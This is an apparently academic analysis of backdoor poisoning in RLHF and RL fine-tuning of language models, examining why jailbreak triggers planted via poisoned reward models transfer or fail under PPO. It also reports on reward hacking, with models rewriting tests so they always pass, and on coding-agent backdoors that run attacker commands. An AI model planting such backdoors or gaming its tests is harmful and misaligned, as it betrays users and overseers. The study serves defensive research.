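If the developer takes the PPO prompts from somewhere else, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, the reward model may never score a response to a triggered prompt, and then its backdoor has no effect, however strong. The policy's behaviour on triggered prompts can still change, but only as a side effect of training on other prompts. An attack that fails for this reason is not evidence about whether PPO can learn from a poisoned reward model.

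Partial reuse, as in Anthropic's mixture of human and generated prompts, makes the trigger rarer. An attacker might get around either problem. OpenAI's PPO prompts came from users of its API, so anyone with an account could have submitted prompts containing a trigger. The attacker could also choose a trigger that people already use. Wang and colleagues' length attack was triggered by questions beginning with "How", which appear in almost any large set of prompts. A string like "SUDO" is less likely to set off the backdoor by accident, but probably only the attacker will put it into the training data.

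### How many triggered prompts PPO gets

Suppose PPO draws its prompts at random in batches of 128 (an illustrative size). If a share $f$ of the prompts contain the trigger, a batch has $128f$ triggered prompts on average and none with probability $(1-f)^{128}$. The table applies these formulas to Rando and Tramèr's dataset and adds the accuracy of their 7B reward models on triggered pairs. Lower accuracy means a stronger backdoor.

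| Poisoning rate (share of comparisons) | Triggered prompts in one epoch | Average per batch | Batches with none | Reward model accuracy, triggered pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 212 | 0.64 | 53% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 425 | 1.28 | 28% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 1,280 | 3.84 | 2% | 38.2% |
| 4% | 1,700 | 5.12 | 0.5% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 2,130 | 6.4 | 0.1% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,250 | 12.8 | under 0.1% | 27.2% |

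At 0.5%, more than half of all batches contain no trigger, but the gaps are short because a triggered prompt still appears in roughly every second batch. Dilution is the bigger problem, since PPO averages over the whole batch and a triggered prompt usually shares its batch with more than 120 untriggered ones.

### What the other prompts teach

The policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes it refuse one request tends to make it refuse similar ones. In Rando and Tramèr's data, a triggered prompt is a harmful request with one word added, and that word has no effect on a policy trained without poison. Training that makes the policy less likely to comply with harmful requests without the trigger will therefore probably make it less likely to comply with triggered ones too, at least at first.

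A rough model shows how lopsided this contest is. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the policy complies with a triggered request and $p_u$ the probability that it complies with an untriggered one. Let $\Delta_t$ be the triggered reward gap and $\Delta_u$ the reward model's preference for refusing when there is no trigger. Finally, let $\kappa$ be the fraction of an update on an untriggered prompt that carries over to a triggered one. If we ignore the KL penalty and PPO's limit on step size, the policy's log-odds of complying with triggered requests change in proportion to

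$$f\,p_t(1-p_t)\,\Delta_t \;-\; (1-f)\,\kappa\,p_u(1-p_u)\,\Delta_u$$

The first term is the push from triggered prompts, and the second is the opposing push from all other prompts. If both compliance rates start out equal and the two reward gaps are the same size, triggered compliance rises only when $\kappa$ is below $f/(1-f)$, which is about 5% when $f$ is 5% and about 0.5% when $f$ is 0.5%. With any realistic amount of carry-over, PPO at first makes the policy refuse more often even when the trigger is present.

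The opposing push weakens as the policy stops complying with untriggered requests, because $p_u(1-p_u)$ shrinks. If $\kappa = 0.5$ (an invented value) and 5% of prompts contain the trigger, the push from triggered prompts exceeds the opposing push once the policy complies with triggered requests about ten times as often as with others. If only 0.5% contain it, the policy has to comply about a hundred times as often. By then it may comply so rarely, with or without the trigger, that PPO has almost no compliant responses left to reward.

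Work on training language models to solve problems makes interference between prompts plausible. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that one update to shared parameters can raise the chance of success on some prompts and lower it on others, and it measures the similarity of two prompts by comparing their gradients. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) argues that, because the model trains on its own samples, problems that are already easy for it supply most of the learning signal, and performance on harder problems can suffer. For a policy that has learned to refuse, an untriggered harmful request is one of these easy problems. Neither paper deals with triggers, so neither shows that interference protected these policies.

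How often the trigger appears affects the course of training, but not which policy exactly maximises the PPO objective. That policy is optimal on each prompt separately, so a prompt's frequency makes no difference as long as it occurs at all. Given a flexible enough policy, unlimited training and the same reward model, triggers in 0.5% of prompts would produce the same backdoor as triggers in 5%.

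### Two epochs at 3%

Rando and Tramèr's longer run partly tests whether the number of triggered prompts determines the backdoor's strength. Two epochs with 3% poison give the policy about 2,550 triggered prompts, and one epoch with 5% poison gives it about 2,130. The 3% run still produced the weaker backdoor, so the number of triggered prompts alone can't explain how strong the backdoor becomes.

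The number of triggered prompts might still explain whether a backdoor appears. Among the 7B policies with randomly chosen poison, the attack failed in the runs with about 1,280 and 1,700 triggered prompts and worked in those with about 2,130 and 2,550. A threshold around 1,900 would fit all four. But four runs are few for estimating a threshold, and the second epoch doubled the length of training as well as the number of triggers.

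Rando and Tramèr concluded that the rate of triggered prompts matters more than their number. Interference from untriggered prompts, which train the policy in the opposite direction, would be one reason. The two-epoch run had about 82,500 of them, compared with 40,400 in the run at 5%. Variety could also matter, because the second epoch repeated the same 1,280 triggered prompts, although the policy wrote new responses to them. Alternatively, the reward model at 3% may have offered less reward for complying.

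### One rate sets two things

The last explanation is hard to rule out because, as Rando and Tramèr point out, a higher poisoning rate both strengthens the reward model's backdoor and gives PPO more triggered prompts.

In the formula above, the push from triggered prompts depends on $f$ times $\Delta_t$, so doubling the reward gap helps the attacker as much as doubling the trigger's frequency. An experiment that raises both together can show that poisoning works, but not whether it failed at lower levels because the gap was too small or because the trigger was too rare. Sanderson and colleagues used one poisoned dataset for both stages, so their results at different poisoning rates have the same ambiguity.

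Wang and colleagues' two length attacks come closest to separating the effect of the trigger's frequency from that of the reward's strength. The trigger was equally common in both, but only the attack that flipped the pairs with the largest differences in length gave the policy a clear backdoor. So even a trigger that appears in at least 5% of the comparisons isn't enough to create a clear backdoor if the reward is too weak. Tests that hold the reward constant and change only the frequency are easier to find outside RLHF.

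### Games in which the attacker sets the frequency

In backdoor attacks on game-playing agents and robots, the trigger's frequency is often a separate setting. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, define it as the proportion of situations in which the trigger appears. Their attacker supplies the simulator in which an agent trains, but never changes the reward. If the trigger appears and the agent doesn't take the attacker's chosen action, the simulator replaces its next few actions with random ones, so the agent usually scores badly. Rathbun and colleagues prove that an agent behaving optimally in this simulator will also take the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears. As with PPO's objective, the guarantee applies to the best possible policy, and a real training run may end well short of it.

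In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested several trigger frequencies. They trained agents to play Atari games against an opponent supplied by the attacker. The trigger is the opponent standing still for four time steps. In Pong, the target behaviour is for the agent to stand still for four steps too. If it does, the opponent starts losing on purpose and the agent scores points. The table shows how often the trigger worked on a Pong agent after PPO training.

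| Chance of starting a trigger during training | Trigger success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 33.4% |
| 2% | 34.7% |
| 3% | 34.4% |
| 4% | 51.3% |
| 5% | 55.4% |

More triggers made the backdoor stronger, but even the lowest rate produced one that worked a third of the time. Success also depended heavily on the game and the agent. At 3%, the backdoor in a PPO agent with memory of earlier play worked 48.0% of the time in Pong, 83.2% in Surround and 91.3% in Boxing, a wider spread than the table shows between the 1% and 5% rates.

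Liu and colleagues' setup avoids the main confound, because making the trigger rarer doesn't have to make the reward smaller. The reward is the game's own score, and a separate setting controls how many points the opponent gives away. Ordinary play also works against the backdoor somewhat, because standing still is usually a bad move.

The percentages don't translate directly into poisoning rates for a chatbot. One game offers many opportunities for a trigger, whereas a prompt in Rando and Tramèr's dataset comes up once per epoch. An untrained agent will also stand still by chance. The results do show that PPO can learn a backdoor from triggers that start only 1% of the time, if the reward is real and the agent happens to perform the behaviour often enough.

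### Two hundred prompts among thousands

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Backdoors in RLVR*, because they planted a jailbreak backdoor in language models. In RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), a program replaces the reward model and checks whether the response contains the right answer to a maths or science problem, or whether code passes its tests. Guo and colleagues used GRPO instead of PPO.

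Their poisoned prompts combine an ordinary problem with a harmful request. The trigger is a long set of instructions that ties the two together, so a model that refuses the request tends to leave the problem unsolved and lose the reward. The attacker poisons only the prompts, and the checking program works as intended.

They added 200 such prompts to 8,000 maths problems, 13,000 science problems or 10,000 coding problems, so the trigger appeared in 2.4%, 1.5% and 2.0% of the prompts, respectively. They also trained models on the 200 poisoned prompts alone. The table gives the attack success rates for maths.

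| Model | Before training | Only poisoned prompts | 2.4% poisoned prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1% | 73.5% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 60.5% | 64.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 71.3% | 73.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.0% | 74.0% | 75.7% |

Mixing the poisoned prompts with forty times as many clean ones did not weaken the attack. If anything, the attack did slightly better in the mixture, and the same holds for nearly every model in science and coding. Guo and colleagues also varied the size of the clean dataset and found that the attack worked about equally well as long as the number of poisoned prompts stayed the same. Rando and Tramèr reached the opposite conclusion about whether the rate or the number of poisoned prompts matters.

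The two results are compatible if the effect depends on the content of the other prompts. A maths problem gives the model no reason to refuse, so the opposing term in the formula above is close to zero. Rando and Tramèr's other prompts were mostly harmful requests on which the reward model favoured refusal.

The success rates make the attack look more effective than it is. Guo and colleagues sampled eight responses to each test request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. If the samples were independent and every request had the same chance of a harmful response, only about 13% of responses would need to be harmful to produce a 67% success rate. The trigger also elicits some harmful responses without any training, since its instructions push models towards answering. And the attackers picked prompts that similar models already complied with some of the time, which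 makes the rewarded behaviour much easier to find during training.

Training on 200 triggered prompts also exposes the model to the trigger many times, because it writes eight responses per prompt in each of five epochs, for a total of about 8,000. Rando and Tramèr's policy at 5% poison would have written about 2,130 responses to triggered prompts if PPO sampled one response per prompt.

Guo and colleagues compared this attack with Rando and Tramèr's, using a 7B reward model trained with 5% of the harmless comparisons poisoned. The RLHF attack gave the weakest backdoor of the methods they tried, which they attribute to a reward signal too weak to change the policy. They say the comparison used only poisoned data, at most 200 examples. If that includes the PPO prompts, every prompt contained the trigger, so dilution can't explain the weak backdoor. But their description of the PPO stage is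 ambiguous, and 200 triggered prompts would be fewer than Rando and Tramèr's PPO runs had even at 0.5%.

### When the backdoor is already there

A shortage of triggered prompts can also help an attacker. If the policy already has a backdoor from SFT and the trigger never appears during reinforcement learning, the policy never shows the target behaviour and so never loses reward for it.

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train coding agents to run an attacker's command whenever a certain keyword appeared in the files they were reading. The researchers then ran GRPO on ordinary coding tasks to repair the damage SFT had done to the agents' coding ability. The attack success rate went from 94.8% after SFT to 96.2% after 12 steps of GRPO for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 84.1% to 83.8% after 22 steps for one with 9 billion.

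These runs were very short. With eight tasks per step and eight attempts at each, the smaller model made 768 attempts. The backdoor was also unusually strong initially, because Syros and colleagues had added one poisoned example for every two clean ones. But they used no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective kept the model close to its backdoored starting point.

Backdoors also largely survived further training in other experiments. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), an SFT backdoor in a tool-using agent worked 99.7% of the time both before and after an epoch of GRPO, while the agent's success at its real tasks rose from 35.4% to 44.6%. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a backdoor from pretraining data weakened only slightly during GRPO, from 24.2% to 20.0%, in a single run. When Liu and colleagues trained a backdoored Surround agent for 128,000 more steps against normal opponents,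 the trigger success rate fell from 83.2% to 69.5%.

Reinforcing good behaviour after a backdoor has been implanted can suppress some backdoors, although Syros and colleagues conclude that it isn't an effective defence. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, PPO with clean data brought the success rate of an SFT backdoor close to zero, though they think this training deactivated the backdoor without eliminating it. Their PPO prompts also lacked the trigger. But those prompts came from the harmless half of Anthropic's data, where the reward model favours refusing harmful requests, and the backdoor consisted of complying with them. Coding tasks don't similarly discourage a backdoor that runs a command.

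Rando and Tramèr's PPO runs used prompts from the same half of the data. The poisoned SFT examples may have made the policy slightly more likely to comply after the trigger, but at a 3% poisoning rate, 97% of the PPO prompts would then have worked against this effect.

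## Does the policy ever produce the behaviour that the trigger rewards?

A reward model can only score what the policy writes. If the policy refuses every triggered request during PPO, the backdoor can't transfer, however large the reward for complying. This is probably why Sanderson and colleagues' attack failed when they poisoned only the comparisons. This explanation is weaker for Rando and Tramèr's policies, which may have complied fairly often before PPO and then stopped too early for the poisoned reward model to make a difference.

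### How many hits can PPO expect?

The hit rate is the share of triggered-prompt rollouts that show the target behaviour. At a poisoning rate of 5%, Rando and Tramèr's dataset has about 2,127 triggered prompts. The table shows how many hits one pass over these prompts would produce if the hit rate stayed at its initial value.

| Starting hit rate | Expected hits, one rollout per prompt | Chance of any hit in the whole run | Chance of a hit on a given prompt with eight rollouts | Expected hits, eight rollouts per prompt |
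| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 213 | over 99.9% | 57% | 1,702 |
| 1% | 21 | over 99.9% | 7.7% | 170 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 88% | 0.8% | 17 |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 19% | 0.08% | 1.7 |

With one rollout per prompt, a policy that complies 0.01% of the time will most likely finish the run without complying once. Sampling eight rollouts per prompt gives PPO eight times as many compliant rollouts on average. If the policy complies 1% of the time, this raises the chance of getting at least one compliant rollout on a given prompt from 1% to 7.7%.

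A rare behaviour also needs more hits than a common one. Suppose that the first token decides whether a response complies, and that each update with a hit makes that token 20% more likely, which is about where PPO's objective stops rewarding a further increase. Reaching 50% then takes about 9 such updates from a start of 10%, 22 from 1%, and 47 from 0.01%. These figures are rough because PPO's limit isn't strict. A policy that starts at 10% can expect more than enough hits, but one that starts at 0.01% can expect only 0.2.

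*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this problem "gradient starvation". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with maths problems. Reinforcement learning might take a model from solving 10% of them to 80%, but a model that solves none will make no progress, because every attempt gets the same reward of zero.

RLHF is slightly different because a reward model gives different scores to different refusals, so PPO still has a learning signal when every rollout is a refusal. In principle, the policy could move towards compliance in small steps, from a flat refusal to a hesitant one to a partial answer. But the poisoned reward model would have to score each step higher than the last, and training on flipped labels doesn't reliably produce such scores. In one poisoned comparison that Sanderson and colleagues print, one response says it has no idea how to do what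 the user asks, the other only remarks that the question is serious, and the flipped label favours the second. A reward model trained on such pairs may move a policy from one refusal to another without bringing it closer to complying.

### A large reward that PPO never found

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) ran PPO with a reward that the policy was very unlikely to find by chance. They were studying whether language models can act on facts they have only read about in training.

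In one experiment, LLaMA-7B was trained to write one-sentence film reviews as a fictional chatbot called Pangolin. A review earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and 10 more if it was in German. The prompts were in English and didn't mention German.

Before PPO, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of the model on descriptions of fictional chatbots. The two datasets were the same except that one included 300 paraphrases of the statement that Pangolin answers in German, but no examples of Pangolin doing so. They then ran PPO 50 times for each version.

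The version without the descriptions never discovered the reward for German. It learned to write enthusiastic English reviews and levelled off at an average reward of 0.94. The version with the descriptions answered in German 88% of the time after 500 updates, with an average reward of 9.16.

The first version failed because PPO had no German rollouts to learn from. A weak reward or a rare trigger can't explain the failure, since German earned about ten times the reward of the best English review and that reward was available on every prompt. The KL penalty is also an unlikely cause. Even at β = 0.3, a nine-point advantage would outweigh a starting probability of one in a trillion, so the policy that maximises the objective would almost certainly have written German.

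The successful version may also have started with few German responses. Another chatbot, which the data described as Spanish-speaking, also without examples, answered in Spanish only about 0.01% of the time before PPO. If Pangolin's German was about as rare, PPO raised it from roughly one response in 10,000 to nearly nine in ten. The bonus was very large and available on every prompt, so a rate of 0.01% might not be enough for a jailbreak backdoor. But the result shows that the difference between a very rare behaviour and an absent one can matter a lot.

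### Poisoning the SFT data as well

Sanderson and colleagues tested something similar with a jailbreak backdoor. They could poison the SFT data, the comparisons, or both.

Their SFT data contained 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 4,500 harmful requests with refusals. To poison an example, they added the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games" to a harmful request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. To poison the comparisons, they flipped labels in the harmless half of Anthropic's data, as Rando and Tramèr had. They tested the policies on 250 held-out harmful requests and counted a response as a success if it agreed to help, even without details.

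The table shows their main PPO results. They poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in the two-stage runs with SFT poison, and 5% of the reward model's comparisons wherever the table lists these as poisoned. In the last three rows, they ran DPO between SFT and PPO.

| Poisoned data | Policy complies with triggered requests when PPO starts? | Backdoor after PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFT data only | Yes, over 90% of the time | Almost none |
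| Reward model's comparisons only | Presumably almost never | Almost none |
| SFT data and reward model's comparisons | Yes, over 90% of the time | Yes, except in the smallest model |
| SFT data and reward model's comparisons, with clean DPO in between | Almost never | Largely suppressed |
| DPO's and reward model's comparisons | Yes | Yes |
| SFT data, DPO's and reward model's comparisons | Yes | Yes |

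In these runs, PPO never created a backdoor that the policy didn't already have, and it kept an existing one only if the reward model rewarded it. Sanderson and colleagues call poisoning the policy and poisoning the reward model complementary, since each fails alone.

For Llama-3 8B, poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples in the SFT dataset was enough to produce a clear backdoor when 5% of the comparisons were also poisoned. That 0.5% is about 22 examples in a dataset of 24,500.

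The result for poisoned comparisons alone comes from the chart whose caption names Qwen 1.7B, probably by mistake. If the caption were right, we could learn little from the failure, because no attack worked on that model under PPO. Llama-3 8B is the most likely alternative, because it is the only model for which Sanderson and colleagues print another full grid of SFT and comparison poisoning rates. That grid supports the same conclusion, since responses to triggered prompts score worse than other responses only when both datasets contain poison.

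In the run with clean DPO between SFT and PPO, DPO stopped the policy from complying after the trigger, and PPO did not bring the behaviour back, although the reward model still rewarded it. If Sanderson and colleagues are right that clean training only deactivates an SFT backdoor, the policy still had a dormant one when PPO began. A few rewarded samples of the behaviour might have been enough to revive it, but a policy that no longer samples the behaviour would not produce them.

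In another experiment, the SFT data and the comparisons had different triggers, with 1% of the refusal examples and 3% of the comparisons poisoned. After PPO, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect on Llama's responses, and the comparisons' trigger had almost none. This suggests that the SFT poison helps by making the policy comply after the particular trigger that the reward model later rewards, not just by making it less inclined to refuse. But the poisoning rate for the comparisons was lower than the 5% in the main experiment, which could also have weakened the backdoor.

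### What else could explain the failure?

The KL penalty would produce nearly the same pattern. After SFT on poisoned data, the starting model already complies with most triggered requests, so continuing to comply incurs almost no penalty. After clean SFT, complying incurs a large penalty. With Sanderson and colleagues' β of 0.3, even the policy that exactly maximises the objective might rarely comply, and more rollouts wouldn't change that.

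The run with clean DPO can't separate these explanations, because Sanderson and colleagues used the DPO policy as the new reference for the KL penalty. A lower β would help the attacker if the penalty is the obstacle, but would do little if the policy never produces the behaviour that the trigger rewards.

Rando and Tramèr build their reward models from the poisoned SFT model. If Sanderson and colleagues did too, the poisoned SFT data could also have made it easier for their reward model to learn to recognise the trigger. The failure after clean DPO is evidence against this, provided that the reward model in that run also started from the poisoned SFT model.

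The attack success rate could also be close to zero because the test missed a part of the backdoor that had transferred. The held-out requests came from the same dataset as the 4,500 refusals, while the prompts for PPO came from Anthropic's conversations. PPO might have trained the policy to comply with some triggered conversations without affecting the kind of requests it had been trained to refuse during SFT.

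The results also leave open whether PPO can amplify a behaviour that SFT has made possible but not common. With 2% SFT poison, the policy already complied over 90% of the time, so PPO only had to preserve that behaviour. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering this, though it used GRPO and had no trigger. Its models worked on arithmetic puzzles by editing two code files, one with the solution and one with the test that checks it. A model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by cheating, for example by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

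Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with GRPO alone, and only two learned to cheat. They then trained the others with SFT on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which involved cheating. The models still almost never cheated after SFT, but GRPO then raised the rate to over 96% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B.

The kind of cheating also depended on the SFT examples. Qwen2.5-7B, which needed them to start cheating, cheated almost exclusively by disabling the test, as the stronger model had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat during GRPO without needing them, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. Each model seems to have amplified the trick it happened to sample.

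Llama3.1-8B received the same SFT examples but still hardly ever cheated after GRPO. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) similarly warns that, in medical agents, reinforcement learning can build on a behaviour the SFT policy sometimes samples, but may reinforce something else instead.

### Did Rando and Tramèr's policies comply before PPO?

Rando and Tramèr claim that their attack also works with clean SFT data, but they do not give a poisoning rate. If they mean 5%, the claim appears to conflict with Sanderson and colleagues' results, in which poisoning 5% of comparisons had almost no effect after clean SFT.

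Both could be right if Rando and Tramèr's SFT policies refused less often, and there are reasons to think they did. Nearly one in five of Sanderson and colleagues' SFT examples was an outright refusal of a harmful request, whereas Rando and Tramèr used the responses that Anthropic's annotators chose. Even in the harmless half of that data, the chosen response was only the safer of two and may still have been unsafe.

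The prompts also make compliance more likely. Many are multi-turn conversations. Rando and Tramèr print eight prompts drawn at random from the test set, and in two of them the assistant has already complied, at least partly, before the policy responds. A policy trained on such conversations may well keep complying.

PPO without poison also made the responses considerably safer than SFT had. This suggests that the SFT model still produced a good deal of unsafe behaviour for PPO to remove, although some of the improvement could have come from replacing mediocre refusals with higher-scoring ones. None of this measures how often the policy produces the behaviour that the trigger rewards.

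If the policies complied with, say, 10% of triggered requests after SFT, a shortage of compliant responses at the start can't explain why the attack failed. At a poisoning rate of 4%, the 1,700 triggered prompts would have produced about 170 compliant responses if compliance had stayed at 10%. But training on untriggered prompts could have taught the policy to refuse everything before those responses had much effect.

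In that case, the sampling problem develops during PPO, and raising the policy's hit rate beforehand might only delay it. In Sanderson and colleagues' runs with clean SFT data, the problem was probably there from the start.

### One refusal for almost every request

The responses that Rando and Tramèr print are consistent with a policy that has stopped exploring. The table counts how many times each of several of their policies gave its most frequent reply in the eight random conversations, with and without "SUDO".

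| Policy | Frequent reply | Ordinary prompts (of 8) | Triggered prompts (of 8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, no poison | "Sorry, what?" | 6 | 7 |
| 7B, 1% poison | "Please don't do this." | 5 | 2 |
| 7B, 4% poison | "Please don't do this." | 7 | 6 |
| 13B, 4% poison | "Sorry, what?" | 4 | 3 |
| 7B, 5% poison | "That is not true", sometimes with "at all" | 5 | 0 |

The 7B policy with 4% poison is the most repetitive. Its other three replies differ from the stock reply by only a word or two, as in "Please don't do that" or "Please do not do this". It gives the stock reply even to a user whose last message only points out that the previous answer was cut off. A policy this repetitive would give PPO very few examples of the behaviour that the trigger rewards.

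The 13B policy with 1% poison isn't in the table because its 16 printed replies are word-for-word identical to those of the 7B policy with 1% poison. Two separately trained models are very unlikely to produce the same 16 replies, so Rando and Tramèr may have printed one model's replies twice.

The repetition probably arose because PPO found a short reply that scored reasonably well on almost any harmful request and kept reinforcing it, a narrowing known as mode collapse. Poisoning didn't cause the repetition, since the unpoisoned 7B policy gave the same reply 13 times out of 16.

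Repetitive replies to ordinary prompts didn't prevent the backdoor either. At 5% poison, the 7B policy gave much the same reply to most ordinary prompts, but its replies to triggered prompts varied and were often compliant. It must have begun to treat the two kinds of prompt differently while it was still producing some compliant responses. At 4%, the policy may have settled on its stock refusal before it began to distinguish them. If the result depends on which happens first, a small difference in the poison could make a large difference in the result, but eight conversations per policy are far too few to show that this happened.

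At 10% poison, the responses to triggered prompts also became repetitive. The 13B policy answered four of the eight triggered prompts with the same two-word expression of agreement. A policy is more likely to produce a reply like that by chance than a detailed harmful answer, so the hit rate may depend more on how often the policy opens by agreeing than on whether it can write a detailed harmful answer.

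The attack at a 3% poisoning rate still failed when Rando and Tramèr added helpful conversations to PPO training, but this doesn't rule out mode collapse, because a policy can answer ordinary questions at length and still give the same reply to every harmful request.

The main problem with the printed replies is that Rando and Tramèr generated them with greedy decoding, whereas PPO sampled its rollouts, which could have been much more varied. Khalifa and colleagues found that their Qwen2.5-7B model cheated on 96.3% of puzzles with greedy decoding and 85.0% with ordinary sampling, so it avoided cheating about four times as often when sampled. They interpret the gap as a sign of mode collapse, but a fully collapsed model would cheat equally often under both methods. If Rando and Tramèr's policy at 4% poison was similar, about 15% of its rollouts may have been something other than its stock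 refusal. Even if only one in ten of those complied, PPO would have had about 25 compliant rollouts to reward.

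## Were the runs stopped before the policy converged?

PPO changes the policy in small steps, so a policy that still refuses triggered requests at the end of a run may only have needed more training. It may also have already converged. Rando and Tramèr's run at a 3% poisoning rate almost certainly ended too early, and the one at 4% probably did too. At their lower rates, and in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, a longer run might have made no difference.

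### What a fully trained policy does

A short calculation gives the policy that exactly maximises the PPO objective. It works for each prompt separately. Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability of response $y$ and $r(y)$ for its score. The aim is to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

while keeping the sum of the probabilities at one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

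$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}$$

The fully trained policy takes each response's starting probability, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. (The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and control theory, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.)

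If every compliant response to a triggered prompt scores $\Delta$ points above every refusal, $Z$ cancels when we divide one probability by the other. Training therefore multiplies the odds of complying by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, which is the earlier log-odds formula in another form:

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Suppose that the starting model complies with one triggered request in a thousand and that $\beta$ is 0.1. A gap of 1 point multiplies the odds of compliance by about 22,000, and the fully trained policy complies 96% of the time. A gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by only 7.4, and the fully trained policy complies about 0.7% of the time. The policy complies half the time when the gap is about 0.69.

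The table gives this halfway gap for three values of $\beta$. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 for PPO, Pathmanathan and colleagues used 0.1 for most of their DPO runs, and Sanderson and colleagues used 0.3 for PPO.

| β | Policy starts at 1% | Policy starts at 0.1% | Policy starts at 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

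A policy that still refuses hasn't finished training if the gap on its own responses is well above the value in the table. If the gap is well below that value, refusing is optimal under the objective, and more PPO won't change that. At Bai and colleagues' setting, almost any positive gap is enough to make refusing suboptimal, so weak transfer would imply that the run was unfinished.

We can't tell which case applies from the published accuracy figures, because accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap and is calculated on responses in the dataset. Neither Rando and Tramèr nor Sanderson and colleagues report the gap on responses that their policies generated.

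The two-class formula also ignores differences in reward within each class. Some refusals score higher than others, and $e^{r/\beta}$ gives the highest-scoring ones a lot of weight. If a tenth of the refusals in the example with a gap of 1 score half a point more than the rest, the fully trained policy complies 58% of the time instead of 96%. A short stock refusal that the reward model happens to score highly can therefore reduce the backdoor's effect even in a run that has converged. Variation among compliant responses helps the attacker in the same way.

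The formula also simplifies the KL penalty by applying it once to the whole response. PPO code usually applies it to each token and adds the reward model's score at the last token, as walkinglabs' online course page *PPO-RLHF* describes. The token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole response, so this simplification doesn't change the optimum unless the code discounts later rewards. For Rando and Tramèr's policies, though, the formula is only approximate, because their objective also rewards the policy for predicting pretraining text.

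### Why a flat reward curve proves little

Developers often judge whether a run has finished by whether the average reward has stopped rising. For a backdoor, this is a poor test.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a proof that measures how far a policy is from finished. If $J(\pi)$ is the reward minus the KL penalty on one prompt, then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

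A policy has converged on triggered prompts when this difference is close to zero on those prompts, regardless of its value on the others. In the example with a gap of 1, a policy that complies only 0.1% of the time falls short by 0.31 points on each triggered prompt. If 3% of the prompts contain the trigger, its average shortfall over all prompts is less than 0.01.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends measuring how well a reinforcement learning method has worked by the reward minus the KL penalty. This is a sensible measure overall, but a policy could score very close to the maximum without having learned anything about the trigger.

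The plain average reward is hardly more sensitive. If compliance on triggered prompts rose from 0.1% to 96%, the average would rise by about 0.03 points. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, chance alone moves the average of a 128-rollout batch by about 0.09, so the whole backdoor could appear without a visible bump in the curve. The course page recommends watching the KL divergence, response length and entropy (how varied the responses are) along with the reward, but batch averages of these would dilute the effect of the triggered prompts just as much.

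Even a curve for triggered prompts alone could look flat long before the end. Suppose that training follows the average gradient exactly and that there is no KL penalty or interference from other prompts. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds of complying is $p(1-p)\Delta$, and $p$ itself changes by $p(1-p)$ for each unit of log-odds, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \propto \Delta\, p^2(1-p)^2$$

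The policy spends about half of the time it takes to go from 0.1% compliance to 50% getting from 0.1% to 0.2%, and almost 90% of it below 1%. The real proportions will differ because PPO implementations usually rescale both the rewards and the updates, but a rare behaviour can plausibly stay rare for most of a run and then quickly become common.

A falling learning rate can also flatten a curve, because it makes each update smaller. Sanderson and colleagues changed the learning rate linearly over the PPO run. If it fell to zero by the end, as is usual with such a schedule, the last third of the run had only 11% of the learning rate summed over the whole run, and the policy would have levelled off whether or not it had reached its optimum.

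### What a second epoch shows

Rando and Tramèr's two-epoch run is the most direct evidence that the policy had not converged. At 3%, the backdoor appeared when a second epoch was added with the same prompts and reward model. If the policy had already maximised the objective after one epoch, the second would not have changed it. The policy must also still have been producing some compliant responses late in training, or the second epoch would have had nothing to reinforce.

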